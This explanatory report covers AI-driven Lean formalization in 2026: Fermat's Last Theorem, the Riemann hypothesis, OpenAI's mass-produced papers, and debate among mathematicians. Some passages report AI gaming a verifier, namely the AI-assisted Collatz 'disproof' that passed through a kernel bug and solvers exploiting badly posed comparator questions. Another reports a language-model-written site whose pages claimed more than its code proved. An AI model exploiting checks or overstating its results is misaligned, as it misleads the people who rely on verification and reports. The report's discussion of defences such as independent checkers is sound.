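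On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized the whole theorem in 11 days. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalization tools, had set out to see how far Claude could get. The first attempts failed because the agents, copies of Claude working in parallel, lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively.

They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind it, describes a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can prove one statement by assuming those beneath it, while other agents work on proving the assumptions. The top theorem is proved once every assumption below it is proved. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, which helps agents find results they can reuse.

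Dozens of agents worked on the proof from August 7 to August 17. They used about six billion output tokens from an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* counts 29,511 theorems in the final proof, along with about 533,000 supporting lemmas. The code had over 13 million lines, including about 2.5 million of generated boilerplate.

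Humans wrote no mathematics during the run and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Peng occasionally set priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents built on Mathlib, followed a published account of the proof, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier formalization of part of the theorem.

The agents also made mistakes. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones. About an hour and a half before the proof was complete, an objection from another agent led one agent to recheck a lemma it had approved. It found that the lemma was false and that it had cancelled a multiplication that cannot be cancelled. On a clock, for example, 2 × 1 and 2 × 7 both give 2, so cancelling the 2 would wrongly make 1 and 7 the same hour.

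The agents' time estimates were far too long. On the morning of the fifth day, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem of Barry Mazur, and the agents finished it that evening.

### How the proof works

Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p. The proof turns this solution into an elliptic curve, the Frey curve, with equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). When the solution is arranged suitably, the curve's discriminant, which records the primes where the curve degenerates, is (abc)²ᵖ/2⁸. Any odd prime that divides the discriminant therefore does so a multiple of p times, which would make the curve very strange.

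Mazur's theorem shows that a set of symmetries attached to the curve, its mod p representation, does not break into simpler pieces. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, meaning its numbers of solutions modulo different primes match the coefficients of a modular form. It starts at the prime 3 with a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell, switches to 5 if 3 doesn't work, and extends modularity from there to the whole curve.

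Every modular form has a level, a whole number that here depends on the primes where the curve degenerates. Each odd prime among these appears in the discriminant to a power that is a multiple of p, so a theorem of Ribet can remove them all from the level without losing the mod p representation. This leaves a cusp form of weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists, so the equation has no solution.

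Anthropic's version of this argument works only for primes p of at least 17. One step of Mazur's argument requires the numerator of (p − 1)/12, in lowest terms, to be greater than 1. The step fails for p = 13 because the fraction equals 1. For every prime from 17 up, the fraction is greater than 1, so its numerator is too.

To prove Fermat's Last Theorem, it is enough to rule out solutions for exponent 4 and for odd prime exponents. Every whole number n above 2 is divisible by some m that is either 4 or an odd prime. If n = mk, then aⁿ = (aᵏ)ᵐ, so a solution with exponent n would also give one with exponent m. The case of 4 goes back to Fermat.

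The remaining primes, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, are all regular, which limits how badly unique factorization fails in a number system built from the p-th roots of 1. Ernst Kummer proved the theorem for regular primes in the nineteenth century, and Buzzard explained on Xena that Best, Birkbeck, Brasca and Rodriguez had already formalized that case. The smallest irregular prime is 37, so the two formalizations overlap.

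### What Buzzard thought it was worth

Buzzard compiled the proof himself and ran a program called comparator, which confirmed that the proof established the expected statement from the permitted axioms. He wrote that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing", because as far as he could tell it faithfully followed the early literature on a theorem that experts already believed. But if machines could formalize thousands of pages in 11 days, he expected them to start formalizing new research as it appeared, which would make refereeing much less painful.

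Buzzard had ties to the result. Anthropic showed him the proof before announcing it, included his praise in the announcement, and gave him access to a machine with 500 GB of memory for exploring the code. His own project was also one of the proof's sources. These ties are a reason to be careful with his enthusiasm, but they matter little to whether the proof is correct, because Anthropic published the code and others can run the same checks.

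The code's lasting value is more doubtful. It takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, even with 96 processor cores. Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib, and that it proves several of the deepest theorems only in the special cases needed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone who needs Ribet's theorem for a different problem may have to formalize it from scratch. In October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warned that rushing to formalize everything would at best waste resources.

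Buzzard's statement for the announcement was more hopeful. He said AI formalizations were now "robust enough to be built upon", and cited the proof's many layers. The layers show that agents can build on each other's work within a project, but not that mathematicians will want to use the result. The smaller Erdős formalization is better evidence of reuse, because within a week its general number theory had moved into a separate library, TauCeti, where other projects could import it.

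Buzzard also still had to add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and create an interactive document for exploring the modern proof, as he had promised his funder. He doubted that Anthropic would create such a document. He also wondered whether the company had spent more than his £1 million. Formalizing a major theorem may not always be so expensive, since Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes) in three days using three personal subscriptions.

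### The Annals Challenge

Buzzard had described a slower part of formalization on August 13, while Claude's agents were still working on Fermat. His postdoctoral researchers had written Lean statements, without proofs, of 50 theorems published in the *Annals of Mathematics* since 2020, covering about a fifth of the journal's papers from those years. In Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, he invited people to state more of the journal's theorems in Lean.

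He thought it would be very hard to get close to 100%. Some theorems are about Fukaya categories or cuspidal automorphic representations, and missing definitions were again the obstacle. His team had already added many definitions to Mathlib for the 50 it managed.

The successes of 2026 mostly avoided this difficulty. Fermat's Last Theorem is about whole numbers, and the unit distance problem is about points in a plane. Claude had to define much more complicated objects in the proof of Fermat, but a poor definition there could not change the meaning of the final statement. In a theorem about automorphic representations, the definition is part of the statement, so an expert has to check it even if a machine wrote the whole proof.

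### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis can also be stated using definitions already in Mathlib. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had verified every step.

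In March 2023 Buzzard had guessed that nobody would be able to get such a proof within ten years by typing in the question and pressing a button. This one arrived in under four years. Alpöge guided Claude to the approach before it outpaced him, so it was not quite the push-button proof Buzzard had described. But his larger expectation, that machines would mainly help mathematicians with lesser tasks for a decade, was badly wrong. In July he had said that AI could not yet create a long, delicate proof, and within four months it had done so. Forecasters misjudged the pace too. A week before the announcement they still expected a proof around 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

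The day after Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard published a guest post in which Taylor explained how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model could now check their own papers in Lean. Buzzard wrote in his introduction that if someone had shown him the post in 2024 and told him this was life in 2026, he suspected he "would not have believed" them.

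## What a Lean check shows and what it leaves out

Nine days before Taylor's post, Buzzard published a guide explaining what it means when someone announces that Lean has checked a proof. His main example was a batch of AI-written mathematics far too large for ordinary refereeing.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, six weeks before Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann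 hypothesis.

The published counts of Lean-checked work are easy to misread because they measure different things. Buzzard wrote on Xena that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, while Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. Buzzard also mentions 290 theorems with Lean code, but that figure counts theorems, not papers, so it need not match 45% of 722 papers.

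The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. It had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Buzzard has long feared that errors spread through the Langlands program as this sign error did, though OpenAI withdrew the affected papers after only a day.

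### Is it the right theorem?

Buzzard suggests four questions to ask about a Lean project. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? And does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? He had no reason to think OpenAI's code would fail any of these tests, but for many of the papers nobody had finished running them.

Software can do most of the work on the last three questions, but a person has to answer the first. Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks roughly like this:

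```
def FLT_wrong : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The sign `ℕ` stands for Lean's natural numbers, so a, b and c can all be 0. Then both sides equal 0 when n is 3, and the statement is false. Excluding that single case isn't enough, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³ also refutes it. The repair is to require positive numbers:

```
def FLT_repaired : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c →
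    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Anthropic's formal statement includes these conditions, as Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, shows.

The first version is a fairly safe mistake because it is false, so any attempt to prove it will fail. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the author had restricted n to multiples of 4, Lean would accept a proof, but that proof would cover only the case Fermat settled himself.

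Buzzard found the same kind of gap in OpenAI's release. For about 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, in every dimension and characteristic. The conjecture is that the multiplicity of a local ring, a number that measures how badly a shape behaves near a point, cannot go down in a flat extension of the ring. The headline theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a result Buzzard still considers impressive. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were complete.

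Reading a formal statement can take a minute or several weeks. The statement of the 7/8 result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so there isn't much to get wrong. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is at the other extreme. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification, and the formal statement is in the AI-written library TauCeti. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 define the terms in the theorem, including the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family.

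Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, which is the test he had earlier proposed for reductive groups. This test would catch a garbled definition that left a real sporadic group off the list, but it is less likely to catch definitions that are too broad. If one family on the list accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless.

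### Does the code prove it?

Compiling the code can require a very large computer, as Buzzard found with Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Whether the code compiles can also depend on the version of Lean, because new releases sometimes break old files.

Code can also compile without proving the intended theorem. The crudest trick is to declare the theorem as a new axiom and then cite it. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three: the axiom of choice, a rule that makes equivalent propositions equal, and a rule for treating related objects as equal. A subtler trick is to change a definition so that the final line looks right but means something else. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones and recommends checking both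 with comparator, the program Buzzard ran on Anthropic's proof.

Comparator needs two files. Someone the user trusts writes the first, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The second comes from whoever claims to have a proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which keeps the untrusted code away from the rest of the computer, and makes sure that every definition used in the statement is the same in both. It then checks the proof's axioms against a permitted list and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. The user must not have compiled the untrusted file beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the trusted one.

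These checks compare one formal statement with another, so comparator is only as good as the trusted file. Lean's *Comparator* describes how a solver could exploit a badly designed question. The file might ask for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, with its author hoping for either "true" or "false". The solver can instead supply the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove, correctly, that it is equivalent to itself.

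### The false disproof of Collatz

Buzzard's fourth question became urgent in July 2026. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did an older version of nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language.

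The disproof was invalid, and de Moura (2026) explains how it passed Lean's check in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can build new types of object out of old ones, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To handle this nesting, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the definition had a parameter that none of its data used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type before the kernel had checked it. An ill-formed expression in that position could be used to prove a contradiction, which implies every statement, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

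In ordinary use, an earlier stage of Lean catches the bad expression, so only code that sent a definition straight to the kernel could trigger the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

Nanoda did check the spot that the kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug. The disproof used an expression that both wrongly accepted. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

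Lawrence Paulson, who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against relying on second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that the main kernel let through. He compared using one to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too. But two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in security had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Independent checkers are therefore useful, but two checkers can fail on the same proof, and an AI looking for a way to get a proof accepted may find such a case.

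By October Lean came with four additional kernels. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The proof relies on the official kernel and on the consistency of set theory, and a compiler bug could still cause errors. To reduce that risk, the developers translated con-leche into a second programming language and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

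The new checkers were soon used on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By the evening of November 20, the day of the announcement, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that nanoda, con-leche and a third checker accepted them. The main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the project's copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, which rules out tampering with the library's definitions.

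With checks like these, a kernel bug is now one of the less likely reasons for a Lean claim to mislead. Errors in describing what the code proves are more common. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of 26 of its own Lean files using Buzzard's four questions. Instances of a language model wrote the site. Every kernel accepted the files after two that no longer compiled were repaired, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the code proved.

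### Correct code that nobody uses

Buzzard's guide is about whether to believe a theorem. A month earlier, Avigad, Buzzard and five other experts in formalization had argued that this is often the wrong thing to care about. They pointed out that nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof of it is valuable only for what people can do with the code, such as generalizing the theorem or finding connections to other subjects.

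Their main example is Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in 8 dimensions. A team of mathematicians was formalizing it when the start-up Math Inc. finished the formalization with AI in February 2026. The team tried to clean up the AI-generated code, but this took more effort than it was worth. They threw it away and carried on with their own version, with plenty of help from AI.

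The authors think a rushed attempt to formalize all of mathematics could not only waste money but also discourage good research, disrupt the customs that research depends on and set the field back decades. In their view, "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." They don't fully explain why bad code would do such lasting harm when others can throw it away, as the sphere-packing team did. The most likely reason is that few people will spend years carefully doing work that a company has already announced as done, because they would get little credit for it.

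They still want nearly every definition, theorem and proof to have a formal version eventually. They propose a large, coordinated effort to build a high-quality library that covers the frontiers of research. AI systems would write formal proofs as they worked and check each step in Lean, which would catch false reasoning early. They also invite the AI companies to take part. They praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance problem and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function, because both added to people's understanding and other mathematicians built on them.

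Others want to move much faster. On September 8 Jared Lichtman launched a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code, and Hales reports that he invited people to imagine the next trillion lines. Hales gives a reason to want this even if the code is ugly. He values mathematics most for its consistency and its reliability as a support for science, and a library of checked theorems provides both. Formalizing his own proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work.

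Axiom's work on the classification of finite simple groups supports his side better than Fermat does. The classification was Buzzard's own example of bad record-keeping, and the existing literature on it is unpleasant to read. A complete formal proof may be unpleasant to read too, but it preserves the argument even if the experts die before they finish writing it down.

Quick formalization is also useful when nobody else needs to read the code. Mitchell Taylor divides a long paper on differential equations into five or six parts and has an AI formalize each one. Once a part passes Lean's check, he can take more risks with the rest because he knows that part is correct. He also reports that AI-written Lean improved dramatically between February and November, so the sphere-packing failure may no longer reflect what AI can do. One of his collaborators used AI to build the core of a reusable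 library on Banach lattices (spaces of functions with an ordering) in two months.

Avigad and colleagues accept that correctness matters more when a result is new. In September OpenAI announced solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that blow up in finite time. The written proof was mostly incomprehensible, but there seems to be little doubt about the result because of the Lean version. The objection Avigad and colleagues raise is strongest for old theorems whose proofs mathematicians already trust, where the code has to be useful for something other than confirming correctness.

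### To grieve, or not to grieve?

On October 1, five days before OpenAI's release, Buzzard wrote about colleagues who were upset by what AI was doing to mathematics. The Xena Project's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) sorts them into the four stages of grief that come before acceptance in Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's model: denial, anger, bargaining and depression. Buzzard himself wakes up every morning excited about the future of his field.

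Buzzard lists people he knows under "depression", including a doctoral student who was stuck on a lemma until ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt. He puts the Association for Human Mathematics under "denial". Its members promise not to publish AI-generated work and can also choose to stop using AI in their research altogether. Peter Scholze, a prominent member who had asked for the Liquid Tensor Experiment six years earlier, has said he will not use AI and is prepared to "die on that hill".

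Buzzard applies the label "bargaining" to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a committee of senior mathematicians that includes three Fields Medallists. On September 29, OpenAI was, in Buzzard's words, "sitting on" a large number of results from its internal model. That day the group declined to endorse this practice and asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use, to release their results responsibly, and to pay for work on understanding them.

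OpenAI said that it had drawn on this advice when it published the 722 papers, and it promised to fund workshops and conferences. But it also said that it was important to keep testing its internal models on mathematics, which the group had asked it to stop doing. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that the Association for Human Mathematics called the release a display of power, complained that mathematicians had never asked for it and urged them to stop working with the company. Terence Tao shared the association's statement. Buzzard and his co-authors found the mathematics astonishing and important but accused OpenAI of a "remarkable disregard for readers".

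The stages of grief describe some people's feelings well, but they are a poor description of their arguments. Denial means refusing to believe that something has happened, but Scholze's position doesn't depend on AI being weak, because a person can accept that a machine proves theorems and still decline to use it. Some members of the association also worry about what AI will do to the planet or to humanity, which is a reason to object however good the mathematics is. The advisory group's requests are a policy proposal, and almost any proposal to a more powerful party could pass for bargaining. Because the stages end in acceptance, they also make disagreement with Buzzard look like a phase that people will get over.

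The critics' best argument is about what mathematics is for. In September, 25 Fields Medallists acknowledged that AI can solve major problems, but argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving them is only a proxy for understanding and that the companies' race to do so is harming the field. Scholze gives an example from elliptic curves, whose rank measures how plentiful their rational points are. Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun's curve of rank 29 came with a geometric explanation, but the newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only equations, and Scholze said that "we didn't *learn* anything really".

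A Lean check can't settle this objection, because an unexplained curve would pass it as easily as an explained one. Buzzard doesn't dismiss the objection. He observes that the deepest AI proofs so far have usually come with a badly written paper or none at all, and that a Lean proof gives little clue to where the new ideas are. When people on social media accused mathematicians of moving the goalposts by suddenly praising understanding, he defended his colleagues, writing that experts have known for decades that prize-winning results bring new understanding as well as a new theorem.

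Buzzard expects some of the people on his list to argue strongly that they are not grieving at all, and he says he doesn't mean the list as a criticism of any of their positions. He and his six co-authors hope that good formal libraries will give mathematicians more to explore and understand. Like Scholze, he wants a proof to provide understanding.
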